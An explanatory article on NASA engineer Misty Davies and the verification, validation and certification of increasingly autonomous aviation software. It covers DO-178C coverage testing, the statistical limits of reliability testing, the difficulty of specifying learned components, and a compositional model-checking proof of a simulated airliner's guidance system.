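# Misty Davies on verification and validation of increasingly autonomous aviation systems

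## Davies's work and how aircraft software is approved

Misty Davies is an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. She works on the safety of flight-critical systems, whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft. She focuses on how to show that an aircraft is safe when software takes over tasks that pilots and air traffic controllers now do. The long-established process for approving aviation software relies on written requirements and extensive testing. Davies and her colleagues have argued that this process is not enough for highly autonomous aircraft, and they have worked on supplementing it with mathematical proof, simulation and in-flight monitoring.

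Davies earned her master's and doctoral degrees at Stanford University and interned at Ames while she studied, she recounts in *Misty Davies*, a profile on NASA's website. The Ames engineer Karen Gundy-Burlet mentored her in adaptive control, the design of controllers that adjust themselves when the aircraft's behaviour changes. Davies returned as a contractor in 2008, joined the staff in August 2009, and worked as a research computer engineer on problems in next-generation flight software.

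By 2020 she was deputy manager of System-Wide Safety, a NASA project on keeping aviation safe as new aircraft and kinds of operation arrive. In an interview that year with Fierce Electronics, *As autonomous aviation systems advance, NASA seeks to keep the skies safe*, she described her job as planning, finding resources, meeting milestones and talking to other agencies and industry. She said students did most of the purely technical work she was still involved in. NASA's project documents from these years therefore set out the plans of an organisation she helped to run and are not a reliable guide to her personal opinions.

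NASA's leaflet *A New Era in Aviation Is Here!* (2021) lists Davies as project manager and Kyle Ellis as her deputy. Ellis later took over the post, according to NASA's *System-Wide Safety Project* page. In May 2024 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the field's professional society in the United States, made Davies a Fellow, a rank it had given to 2,064 people since 1934, according to NASA's *Dr. Misty Davies* (2024). At the end of 2024 she was Associate Chief for Aeronautics Systems in the Intelligent Systems Division at Ames and technical advisor for assurance and safety to the NASA programme that contains System-Wide Safety. The most recent list of the project's leaders, NASA's *System-Wide Safety Project Leadership* (June 2026), names her as Safety Liaison.

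### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

Jet airliners have thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If one opens in the air, the crew may lose control, so the software has to keep the reversers locked until the aircraft is on the ground. Suppose the engineers require that the reversers unlock only when the left main wheels carry weight, the right main wheels carry weight, and the pilot has pulled the lever.

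Verification means checking that the software meets this requirement, while validation means checking that the requirement itself is right. In a strong crosswind, an aircraft may touch down on one side and roll for some seconds before the other side takes any weight. Software that met the requirement would keep the reversers locked during those seconds, when the pilot may need them most. The software would therefore pass verification even though the requirement would fail validation.

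In the 2010 tutorial *Verification & Validation for PHM*, Guillaume Brat, who worked on software engineering in the Intelligent Systems Division at Ames, gave the usual short distinction between verification and validation, commonly abbreviated "V&V". In verification, engineers ask "Are we building it right?", and in validation they ask "Have we built the right thing?" Brat also warned against equating validation with testing. Tests of the complete system can serve either purpose. Engineers are verifying the system when they test it against the requirements, and validating it when they push it beyond the conditions the requirements cover to look for something the requirements missed.

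Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that the reversers are safe enough to use. V&V supplies much of that evidence. Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance that the aircraft meets the safety rules. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### From hazard to test

Davies told Fierce Electronics that civil aviation is very averse to risk, and that society has therefore adopted rigorous rules and processes. In his talk *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems*, Alwyn Goodloe, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, says that a company that wants to build a large passenger aircraft notifies the FAA, which replies with more than 1,500 safety criteria. The company may then make its own argument that the aircraft is safe or follow guidelines that the FAA has already approved.

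Under the guidelines, engineers assess hazards before they turn to software. They list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one failed or acted at the wrong moment. They grade each result as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A thrust reverser that stays shut after landing lengthens the landing run, but one that opens in flight could destroy the aircraft, so engineers base the rigour of the function's development on the worse case. The grades correspond to levels of rigour, from D for minor to A for catastrophic.

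Next the engineers examine the proposed design and trace how failures of its parts could combine to produce each hazard. They may add protections, such as a second computer of a different make that must agree before the reversers unlock. If two parts are independent, so that no single fault defeats both, the guidelines can allow a lower level for an individual part, but the company must show that the parts are independent. Goodloe cautions that engineers generally cannot quantify how much such an arrangement improves safety, so the company and the FAA have to rely partly on judgement.

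DO-178C is the guidance document for airborne software. A committee of RTCA, an American standards body, wrote it jointly with EUROCAE, its European counterpart, to replace DO-178B. Developers write requirements, refine them into a design, and write the code, and reviewers check each stage against the one before. Developers must also maintain traceability, a record that links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links can be followed in both directions, which makes it possible to find requirements that have no test and code that meets no requirement and could cause unintended behaviour.

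Tests based on requirements can miss parts of the code, so developers also measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

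The reverser requirement has three conditions, each true or false, which makes 2³ = 8 combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC. In one test, all three conditions are true and the reversers unlock. In each of the other three, a different condition is false while the other two are true, and the reversers stay locked. A decision with *n* independent conditions normally needs at least *n* + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination. The four tests still detect the error if a programmer leaves out one of the wheels. They don't reveal the crosswind landing problem, because the code and the tests both follow a requirement that is itself wrong.

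Brat writes in *Advanced Software V&V for Civil Aviation and Autonomy* that the DO-178C process assumes that the requirements are correct and complete. Validation therefore relies heavily on the hazard analysis done before the software is developed and on later tests of the whole aircraft. A DO-178C software level reflects how demanding the process was, not a measured failure rate. Engineers infer that Level A software is fit for the most dangerous functions because it has been through the most demanding process.

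DO-178C widened the range of evidence a developer may offer. Brat's *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems* described DO-178B as relying heavily on testing. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers claim credit for formal verification, which is mathematical proof, usually by computer, that a model of a system always has a stated property.

FAA staff examine only some of this material themselves. The agency appoints Designated Engineering Representatives, engineers with authority to find on its behalf that technical data meet the rules, and it delegates similar powers to whole organisations within the large manufacturers. Manufacturers' own employees therefore do much of the checking. The arrangement is practical because they know the design well, but the company that wants the approval also pays their salaries.

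### What "increasingly autonomous" means

In 2014 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation*. Davies called it "still valid" in her 2020 interview, and its vocabulary is common in her field. The committee chose the phrase "increasingly autonomous" so that it would not be limited to aircraft that need no pilot. The phrase covers everything from present-day automatic systems, such as autopilots, to the sophisticated systems that a fully autonomous aircraft or air traffic control system would need. Systems further along this range do more complex tasks for longer periods, with substantially less human intervention. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), a study of verification for urban air transport, gives the simpler reason that people in civil aviation expect autonomy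 to grow gradually.

Autonomy in this sense is how much a system does without a person. Machine learning is a way of producing a system's behaviour by training it on data instead of writing rules by hand. The two often occur together, but a system can have one without the other. An unmanned aircraft that flies a fixed route and returns home when it loses its radio link may run entirely on hand-written rules. In NASA's prototype controller for the F-15, a piloted fighter, a neural network could learn how the aircraft flew after damage and take over from the ordinary controller, but a pilot still decided where to go.

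The National Academies committee also used two terms that do not correspond to this distinction. Adaptive systems change their behaviour in response to their surroundings and learn from real or simulated experience. Nondeterministic systems may respond differently to identical inputs, whether or not they learn. A neural network that engineers train once and then freeze will usually give the same output for the same input, so a learned component need not be nondeterministic. The committee expected many advanced systems to be adaptive, nondeterministic or both, and it was mostly concerned about the assurance of those systems.

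The committee listed fourteen barriers to greater autonomy in civil aviation, from radio bandwidth to public concern about privacy. It did not rank them all, but it identified four as especially hard: the certification process, V&V, the way adaptive and nondeterministic systems make decisions, and whether people would trust such systems. It listed trust separately because people may not trust an aircraft even if it is certified. The committee recommended eight research projects. The four it considered most urgent and most difficult concerned the behaviour of adaptive and nondeterministic systems, operation without continuous human oversight, modelling and simulation, and new standards for V&V and certification.

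The committee credited the existing rules with much of the high safety of American aviation, but judged current V&V methods insufficient for advanced autonomous systems. It pointed out that the FAA had faced major new technologies before, including composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, in which electronic signals replace mechanical links between the pilot and the control surfaces. It recommended that the FAA again build up its own expertise and issue new guidance and regulations.

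### NASA's programme on flight-critical systems

NASA's organised work on the problem had begun five years earlier, prompted mainly by plans to modernise US air traffic control rather than by autonomous aircraft. Congress had set up a Joint Planning and Development Office to coordinate the modernisation, called the Next Generation Air Transportation System, or NextGen. The office's members included four federal departments, the FAA and NASA (JPDO, 2007). According to Brat (2011), in *An Overview of the V&V of Flight-Critical Systems Effort at NASA*, concern was growing that existing V&V techniques would not cope with the changes, and the planning office gave NASA a mandate to deal with it.

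On 31 March 2009, NASA's Aviation Safety Program issued a request for information on validating new concepts for vehicles and operations, verifying complex integrated and distributed systems, and assuring the safety of software. Graves and Jacobsen, in *Verification and Validation for Flight-Critical Systems (VVFCS)*, counted 34 responses by the deadline in late April. Industry sent 47% of them, and universities and government agencies sent about a quarter each.

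A study and funding followed, with Brat as the study's principal scientist. In *Verification and Validation of Flight-Critical Systems*, Brat (2010) said that NASA's budget proposal called for a focused effort on V&V of complex systems for the first time in many years. Researchers at Ames, Langley and the Dryden flight research centre would share the work with outside partners. The plan was to raise safety and lower cost by moving V&V earlier in development and using formal methods.

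Brat's later figures show why timing is of interest. Engineers introduce 80 to 90% of faults between writing the requirements and writing the code, but catch 96% of faults in testing, when a repair may mean redesign. Brat also attributed 75% of the cost of developing airliner software to V&V, but a set of Brat's slides puts the share at 40 to 50%, so it is uncertain.

The programme had four research themes:

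- Argument-based safety assurance dealt with assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. It ties each test result or proof to the particular claim it supports, a link that Brat found missing when developers merely earned credit under DO-178C for using a formal method.
- Distributed systems covered functions spread over several connected computers. NASA planned a test bench at Dryden built on integrated modular avionics, an arrangement in which different aircraft functions share computing hardware.
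- Authority and autonomy concerned which decisions belong to pilots, to controllers and to automation. Under this theme NASA hired the company Saab Sensis to develop scenarios that would expose problems in assigning authority to automated systems, as Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2013) reported.
- Software-intensive systems covered tools for analysing large bodies of software. One of them, IKOS, examines C and C++ programs without running them and looks for errors such as reading past the end of a stored list.

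Only the authority and autonomy theme was about autonomy. The other themes would have been worth pursuing for a conventional airliner with a crew of two, and much of what NASA later applied to autonomous aircraft grew out of that work.

Davies was a contractor at Ames when NASA sent out the request for information, and she joined the staff that August, after the responses had come in. Brat played the leading role in designing the programme. Davies contributed as a researcher, notably by co-writing a study with Brat and others. The study verified the guidance software of the Transport Class Model, a simulated airliner, part by part.

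## Why testing and certification do not scale to autonomy

In June 2019 Koelling, Davies and Ellis, managers of NASA's System-Wide Safety project, argued on a single slide that testing-based assurance is "not conducive to autonomy or to rapid development" (*SWS High-Level Overview*, 2019). American aviation relies on this slow process, they wrote, and leaves complex decisions to human operators, who are "licensed, not certified". Software that took over those decisions would need certification. They wanted assurance to rest on automated analysis, mathematical proof and other evidence, so that designers could use learned components where the risk is low.

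The slide gives little of the reasoning, but other researchers have supplied it. Approval depends on complete requirements, and nobody can list every situation an autonomous aircraft will meet, so its requirements will have gaps. Testing cannot make up for these gaps because the failures that matter are too rare to appear in any affordable amount of testing. V&V already takes a large share of the cost of software, so much more of it would be hard to afford.

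Each step has critics, several of whom spoke at a workshop that Davies organised with three NASA colleagues in San Diego in January 2016. *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016) summarises two days of talks by people from industry, universities and government. Its findings are participants' views selected by the four organisers, and it attributes no statement to Davies personally. The participant list includes only one person from the FAA, and people at the closing session asked for regulators to join the discussion.

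### Requirements for situations nobody listed

Testers need requirements precise enough to check. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls these "actionable specifications" and uses them to define correctness. A system is correct if, whenever the starting conditions ψ hold and it runs, it finishes in a state where the required result φ holds. For the thrust reversers, φ would state exactly when they unlock. A tester who has φ can mark each result right or wrong.

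The difficulty arises in situations that nobody foresaw when writing φ. In a conventional aircraft, the crew deals with them. In an interview with Fierce Electronics, Davies discussed the example of US Airways Flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson River. Accident investigators had lengthened the checklist for landing on water after an earlier ditching that began at altitude. The crew of Flight 1549 had very little time and had to cut the checklist short. Davies used the case to argue that people should keep the higher-level decisions, but it also illustrates how badly a procedure written for one emergency can fit the next. She also said in the interview that machines are poor at noticing when a situation differs subtly from earlier ones.

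At the workshop, Natarajan Shankar of the research institute SRI said that none of this was new and that engineers had long dealt with the same problems under the name of automation. Lee Pike of Galois, a software verification company, called the challenges of autonomy "just systems challenges" and thought the real difficulty was modelling the environment and its uncertainties.

Shankar and Pike have a point, because requirements for ordinary aircraft are incomplete too. Jim Murphy, who designed a NASA test facility for unmanned aircraft, told the workshop that designers almost always miss some requirements. Airliners are still very safe, so complete requirements are not strictly necessary. But airliners have a crew who can cope with the gaps, and autonomy reduces or removes that protection. Pike's remedy has the same problem, since a model of the environment can omit a situation as easily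 as a list of requirements can.

### How much testing would be enough

The following calculation is general reliability arithmetic and not Davies's own. Suppose that a system must fail less than once in 10⁹ flight hours, and that failures arrive at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without failing:

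e^(−λT) = 0.05, so *T* = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

The test would take one aircraft about 342,000 years of continuous flight, or a thousand aircraft about 342 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours. If engineers then changed the software to fix the fault, they would strictly have to start the test again.

Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA Langley, set out this limit in detail in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the expected time to the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing needed.

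One approach was to extrapolate from the rate at which a program improves as programmers fix it. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But by then the remaining faults would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

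The other was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers also cannot establish independence for very reliable programs, because a shared fault that appears once in 10⁷ hours would probably stay hidden through a century of testing.

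By Butler and Finelli's figures, however, testers could demonstrate the required reliability in 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. This is of little help to aviation, because flight controls typically process ten or more inputs a second. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case and may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard, but concedes that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

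This arithmetic applies to life-critical software in general, which was Butler and Finelli's subject. They saw only two choices: relax the reliability target or give up measuring reliability by experiment. Aviation in effect gave up the measurement and relies instead on the requirements-based process of DO-178C. The limit on testing therefore becomes a problem for autonomy only when the requirements are incomplete. A manufacturer that could not rely on its requirements would have to demonstrate reliability statistically, which is infeasible.

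### What V&V costs

Brat gives two figures for V&V's share of software cost, 75% and 40 to 50%, which appear to conflict. The 75% comes from a 2017 review, in which Brat also said that software and systems together account for more than half the cost of developing a new airliner.

The lower figure comes from a slide by Brat that also has a chart dividing the cost differently: 50% for software V&V, 20% for software development and 30% for everything else. In that chart, V&V is 50/70, or 71%, of the software cost, which is close to the figure in the review. Most likely the "40-50%" is a share of the total cost and the label is wrong. Brat gives no source for any of these percentages. *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems*, a Lockheed Martin presentation (Storm, 2009), put testing at over a third of system development cost for military systems.

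A method fails to scale only if its cost keeps rising as systems become more complex. A task force of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) holds that the cost of verification does. In *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), the task force described the growth of software complexity and aircraft cost as exponential and the cost of verification as unsustainable. It added that attempts to verify earlier in development, including investment in formal methods, had not brought substantial savings. This raises doubts about the approach of Brat's programme at NASA, which set out to cut costs in the same way.

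### Proving what a system must not do

The workshop organisers' first recommendation was to verify what a system must not do instead of what it will do. Andrew Lacher of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, said this was because nobody can evaluate all conditions before a system enters service. A list of prohibitions can be much shorter than a list of correct actions. For example, a delivery drone may meet countless combinations of wind, traffic and obstacles, but a runtime monitor can apply the same rule in all of them, that the drone must stay inside a fixed boundary.

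The workshop did not settle who should write the list. Under the present process, the engineers who assess hazards would write it, and they can overlook a hazard just as they can overlook a requirement. The organisers saw this problem with learning, where they wanted to verify that a system does not learn improper information, "if we could determine what such information is". Florian Adolf of the German Aerospace Center suggested basic rules such as doing no harm to living beings. A computer cannot enforce that rule until it can reliably recognise a living being, which is one of the tasks that engineers find hardest to specify.

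A prohibition can also get in the way of the mission. Kerianne Gross of the US Air Force Research Laboratory described an automatic system that steers F-16 fighters away from collisions. The system must do no harm and must not interfere with the pilot, and she said the second requirement was the toughest for Air Force pilots. An aircraft that is about to break a rule also cannot stop in mid-air. One participant asked how designers could be sure that an intervention leads to a safe state. The proposal therefore works best where sensors can measure the forbidden condition directly, as with position or altitude, and where a safe way out exists.

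Participants also wanted V&V to include probabilistic reasoning, which formal methods handled poorly. Pike suggested approximating the environment with hidden Markov models, which use noisy measurements to infer a situation that can't be observed directly. Engineers could then estimate how likely an aircraft is to reach a forbidden state. But the estimate would depend on data about rare events, and such data are scarce for the same reason testing takes so long.

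### Licensing machines as regulators license pilots

Several discussions at the workshop returned to the idea of licensing autonomous systems instead of certifying them. Human pilots are not deterministic, and nobody proves that they will always act correctly. Darren Cofer of the avionics company Rockwell Collins said people base their trust in human operators on training, operating experience, performance in normal and emergency conditions, and an examination. Some participants wondered whether society tests people that thoroughly or trusts them without much evidence.

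An examiner can infer less from a few good landings by an autonomous system than from the same landings by a pilot. A pilot who lands well in three crosswinds will probably manage a fourth, because people apply what they have learned to similar cases. Danette Allen of NASA Langley told the workshop that autonomous systems could not learn by analogy and often broke when they met something similar but not identical. Systems have improved a great deal since 2016, but the AIAA task force still warned in 2025 that a slightly different input could produce a drastically different control action.

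Goodloe adds that the examination is only part of how people earn a licence. Candidates often must also reach a minimum age, meant to ensure some maturity, and complete an apprenticeship that can last years, during which those who handle a crisis badly drop out. Researchers do not understand what these requirements contribute well enough to reproduce them for a machine.

Machines have some advantages as licensing candidates. An examiner can test one in millions of simulated emergencies, and the result holds for every identical copy. But every copy also shares the same faults, and an update in effect produces a new candidate. Licensing could add useful evidence of competence, but it would not reduce the amount of testing needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Human pilots avoid this problem only because nobody asks them to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

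### When the specification is a data set

Shankar and Pike's objection is strongest for software that engineers write by hand. Goodloe argues that with a learned component, the specification becomes a data set. Engineers who train a network to recognise birds may have many gigabytes of pictures, but they have no statement φ of what makes a bird a hummingbird. They can hold back some pictures and count the network's errors on those, but this statistical result does not define the right answer for inputs unlike any in the collection.

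Test coverage measures also lose much of their meaning for neural networks. The code that runs a network has few branches, so tests can exercise all of it while revealing little about what the network has learned. Researchers have tried requiring tests to activate every neuron, but Goodloe considers that target easy to reach and not very meaningful.

One property that engineers can state exactly is local robustness. A network *N* is robust around an input *x*₀ if small changes to the input leave its answer the same:

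for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ δ, *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀).

Here δ is the largest change allowed. A proof of this property rules out some erratic behaviour near *x*₀, but it does not show that the answer at *x*₀ was right. It also provides little assurance when the weather changes, since that can alter a whole image at once.

A National Academies committee reached similar conclusions in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). It treated training data as the specification of a learned component. It found that researchers were still comparing verification methods on small collections of images, and judged these methods orders of magnitude behind the best perception models. It did not think existing methods could scale far enough to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models used in current AI systems. It called for a new engineering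 discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering.

Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes the committee's chair, George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, whereas safety-critical systems need errors of about 10⁻⁹. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing. At ten images a second, a classifier with 97% accuracy makes about 18 mistakes a minute, but many of them are harmless because the next image corrects them. Even so, Butler and Finelli's target for a ten-hour mission allows only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ dangerous errors per input at that rate, so the rest of the system would have to catch almost all of the mistakes.

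Some learned systems can still be specified. Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, which tells an aircraft how to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. Engineers already know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can state what a learned version must do and check that it does so. Goodloe would limit learning in safety-critical systems to such cases for now. That would exclude perception, where engineers most want learning because they have no effective conventional alternative.

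### New methods or extended standards

At the 2016 workshop, Cofer argued for building on the existing standards. He proposed a supplement for adaptive algorithms, like DO-333 for formal methods, and designs that limit what an autonomous function can do. For example, an adaptive controller might take over only after an aircraft had lost control surfaces and would probably crash anyway. Its mistakes would then add little risk, provided that it never switched on at the wrong time. This arrangement would not suit a learned component that replaces a pilot's vision on every flight.

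European regulators have also chosen to extend their existing assurance methods. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat reviewed draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2021. The agency considered existing methods unsuited to machine learning, so it added objectives for data and training while keeping requirements and safety assessment. One objective is that training and test data be independent, and Brat showed how easily developers can fail to meet it. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so a network trained on one and tested on the other will seem more accurate than it is. To avoid this, NASA's researchers divided their video into blocks and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks.

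Cofer took a similar position at a 2025 AIAA forum, on a panel with Neogi, one of the organisers of the 2016 workshop. Aerospace America, the institute's magazine, reported that the panel dismissed as a myth the idea that certifying aircraft with AI would require an entirely new set of assurance methods. Yet Neogi also belonged to the AIAA task force, which wrote in the same year that verification needed "a new paradigm". The two positions are compatible if hazard assessment and traceable requirements stay and the ways of producing evidence change. The National Academies committee's findings on perception suggest that this change in evidence is far from finished.

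Speakers at a 2026 AIAA forum in Orlando were more cautious. Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University said that there were "no well-established methodologies to validate artificial intelligence", according to Aerospace America. Neogi recommended starting with limited uses that are sure to reduce risk, such as drones that keep firefighters out of dangerous areas, and collecting data from those uses before wider adoption.

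The AIAA task force would go further and stop treating proof of safety as the main goal. It wants developers to manage risk, partly by restricting where and how a system operates, and to weigh what each V&V method adds to safety against its cost. By that standard, the safety gained from formal methods has to justify considerable effort. The part-by-part verification of the Transport Class Model in *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (Brat, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) took several person-months.

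## Proving a flight control system safe part by part

The Transport Class Model is a NASA simulation of a twin-engine airliner weighing about 250,000 pounds (113 tonnes). It has about 5,700 blocks in Simulink, a tool in which engineers draw a system as blocks joined by lines, and several thousand lines of C and C++ code, mainly for the engines and aerodynamics. In 2015 Brat and colleagues reported an attempt to prove that the model's guidance and control software met safety requirements. Davies wrote the paper with five others, and its conclusions are joint.

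The team chose the model because it was unclassified, so other researchers could repeat the work. A different NASA centre had developed it, so the team was in the position of verification experts who receive a finished system for certification. They wrote that finding a suitable system took an extremely long time because most realistic ones are proprietary.

### From federal rules to twenty properties

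The simulator's developers had released it after comparing its behaviour with that of an experimental aircraft. It had no written requirements, so NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center selected relevant federal rules for large airliners. One requires that pilots be able to counteract certain failures of an automatic system without exceptional skill or strength. A narrower requirement under this rule is that the pilot can change from one flight condition to another, such as from climbing to level flight, even after an engine fails.

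The team had 88 requirements at this narrower level, but most were still too general to check. They turned to training material for the Boeing 737, an airliner of the same class, which describes what each autopilot mode should do. For example, they used the 737's Heading Select mode to define the expected behaviour of the simulator's heading controller. They derived 20 properties of the guidance system in this way. They concentrated on whether the right autopilot functions switch on and whether the controllers send suitable commands, and left aside stability, for which control engineers already have well-understood mathematics.

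The wording of property G-120 was still ambiguous. It requires the guidance system to be able to climb at a defined rate, limited by engine performance and airspeed. This could mean that the aircraft must always climb on command, but no faster than the limits allow, or that the system may ignore a command that exceeds the limits. After consulting their aerospace expert, the team chose the first reading.

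### How the proof works

The team translated the Simulink model into Lustre, a language for systems that update all their values together at each tick of a clock. Their translator accepted only basic blocks, so another program first rewrote the more complicated ones. Engineers could compare the original and rewritten models by simulation. The team expressed each property as an observer, a small component added to the model that outputs true as long as the property holds. They then used PKind, a model checker, to try to prove that this output is true at every tick, whatever the inputs.

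PKind uses k-induction, an extension of ordinary mathematical induction. To prove a property *P* by ordinary induction, one shows that *P* holds at the first tick, and that if it holds at any tick it also holds at the next. In k-induction, the checker shows that *P* holds for the first *k* ticks, and then that

*P*(*s*ₙ) ∧ *P*(*s*ₙ₊₁) ∧ … ∧ *P*(*s*ₙ₊ₖ₋₁) ⟹ *P*(*s*ₙ₊ₖ)

for any *k* + 1 successive states that the program's update rules allow. A larger *k* gives the checker more to assume, so it can prove some properties that ordinary induction cannot.

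K-induction can fail to prove a true property because the checker also considers states that the program can never reach. Imagine an autopilot that never switches on its altitude and climb controllers together, and so never issues conflicting commands. If both were on, they could run harmlessly for any number of steps and then issue conflicting commands. The checker can't rule out that sequence, so k-induction can't prove that the commands never conflict, however large *k* is. An engineer can solve the problem by first proving that the controllers are never on together and giving that fact to the checker.

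Compositional verification establishes such facts one component at a time. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a contract stating that if its inputs meet certain assumptions, its outputs meet certain guarantees. If one component has property *P* whenever condition *A* holds, and another always makes *A* true, then the two together have property *P*. The checker never has to analyse the insides of both at once.

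### Proving that the aircraft responds to a climb command

Climbing is the job of the flight path angle (FPA) controller. The flight path angle, γ, is the angle between the aircraft's path and the horizontal, and γ꜀ is the angle commanded. The altitude controller can also ask for a change of angle, *a*, and the FPA controller receives the sum *a* + γ꜀. The team split G-120 into four properties of individual components:

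- G-180, for the mode logic: if the pilot has selected FPA mode and is not moving the stick, the FPA controller is on.
- A1, also for the mode logic: if the pilot has not selected altitude mode, the altitude controller is off.
- A2, for the altitude controller: when it is off, *a* = 0.
- FPA1, for the FPA controller: when it is on, it raises the pitch command above its previous value if its input is greater than γ, and lowers it if its input is less than γ.

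Suppose that the pilot has selected FPA mode but not altitude mode, and is not moving the stick. By A1 the altitude controller is off, so by A2 *a* = 0, and the FPA controller receives exactly γ꜀. By G-180 it is on. FPA1 therefore implies that

if γ꜀ > γ, the pitch command rises, and if γ꜀ < γ, it falls.

This is the team's formal version of G-120, which they checked for commanded angles between 1 and 10. A2 is the only property of the altitude controller that the argument uses, so engineers who redesign that controller only have to prove A2 again. They can also reuse G-120 in other proofs. The proof of G-140, which concerns climbing to a set altitude, relies on G-120 and on the property that the aircraft stays within 250 feet of the target once it gets there.

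### Errors, proofs and effort

A2 was false in the model the team received, because the altitude controller produced output even when it was off. The pilot's controls failed to override the autopilot on all three axes, and the limit on bank angle was a fixed number when it should have come from a selector. Two requirements also conflicted. G-180 originally required the FPA controller to switch on whenever the pilot selected its mode, but G-210 gave control to the altitude controller near the target altitude if the pilot had selected both modes. The software faults show that the method detects faults of this kind. They are not evidence of dangerous faults in a real airliner, because the team attributed them to an incomplete model and a modelling mistake.

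After the corrections, PKind proved some properties directly, in an average of 2 seconds. It failed to prove others within five hours, and two more checkers, Kind 2 and Zustre, failed on the same ones. The team thought that most likely no value of *k* would have worked, in which case a faster computer would not have helped. The proofs succeeded once the team split these properties into parts.

Brat and colleagues probably proved six properties by parts and eleven directly, and left three unproved because they concerned equipment, such as spoilers, that the simulator did not include. These counts are uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. In one passage they list properties 1 to 6 as proved directly and 7 to 17 as needing to be split, but their table gives supporting assumptions only for 1 to 6, which include G-120, and they write in their lessons that six requirements needed splitting.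 They also count property 17 as both proved and unproved, so the number unproved is either three or four.

The team estimated the effort as follows:

| Work | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Building tools | 0.50 |
| Preparing the models | 0.50 |
| Finding the properties | 0.25 |
| Relating them to the model | 0.50 |
| Stating assumptions about physics | 0.50 |
| Constructing the compositional arguments | 0.25 |
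| Running the proofs | 0.20 |
| Preparing a safety case | 0.50 |

The total effort was 3.2 person-months, and running the proofs took about 6% of it, so even an instant model checker would have saved little effort. Almost half went into deciding what to prove, stating the assumptions and splitting the properties. Some of the remaining work, such as building the translator, would not have to be repeated in full on the next project.

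Software has since taken over part of this work. *A Hypergraph-based Formalization of Hierarchical Reactive Modules and a Compositional Verification Method* (2024) describes a compositional mode now in the Kind 2 model checker. Engineers still have to know what the contracts should contain and annotate the components with them. The checker then uses the contracts in place of the components' full details.

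### Correct commands and assumed physics

The proof of G-120 shows that the controller sends a pitch command in the right direction, but not that the aircraft climbs. The team assumed that the other controllers and the physics of flight would turn the command into a climb, and aerospace experts used their judgement to confirm such assumptions. Near a stall, a command to raise the nose could bring the aircraft closer to stalling, yet the formal property would still hold. The formula also omits the English requirement's limits on engine performance and airspeed. Only eight of the requirements, six about mode logic and two about operating limits, needed no assumptions about physics.

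The proofs are also about a model, and the simulator was never meant to become production aircraft software. PKind's solver could not fully handle trigonometric functions, so the team replaced them with arbitrary functions. The replacement is safe because a proof that holds for any function also holds for sine. But it can produce false counterexamples. The team removed those by adding constraints, which must be true of the real function for the proof to remain valid.

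None of the components was learned. The engineers could state A2 because they knew what a disabled altitude controller should do. The study therefore supports using compositional proof for conventional flight software, including the conventional parts of an autonomous aircraft, but it does not address the lack of specifications for learned components.

### Rockwell Collins and the four-computer system

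Darren Cofer, who later argued at the 2016 workshop for building on existing standards, worked on a companion study at Rockwell Collins. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) examined a design in which four computers cross-check one another while flying the Transport Class Model. It dealt mainly with computer and sensor failures, which the other study had hardly touched. NASA funded the work, and it used the same requirements as the other study, so it is not an independent replication.

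The Rockwell Collins team first wrote a contract for each component, and their tool AGREE checked that the contracts of the parts implied the contract of the whole. A manufacturer could give such contracts to suppliers as specifications before anyone had built the parts. Brat's team started with a finished model and had to work out contracts that its components satisfied.

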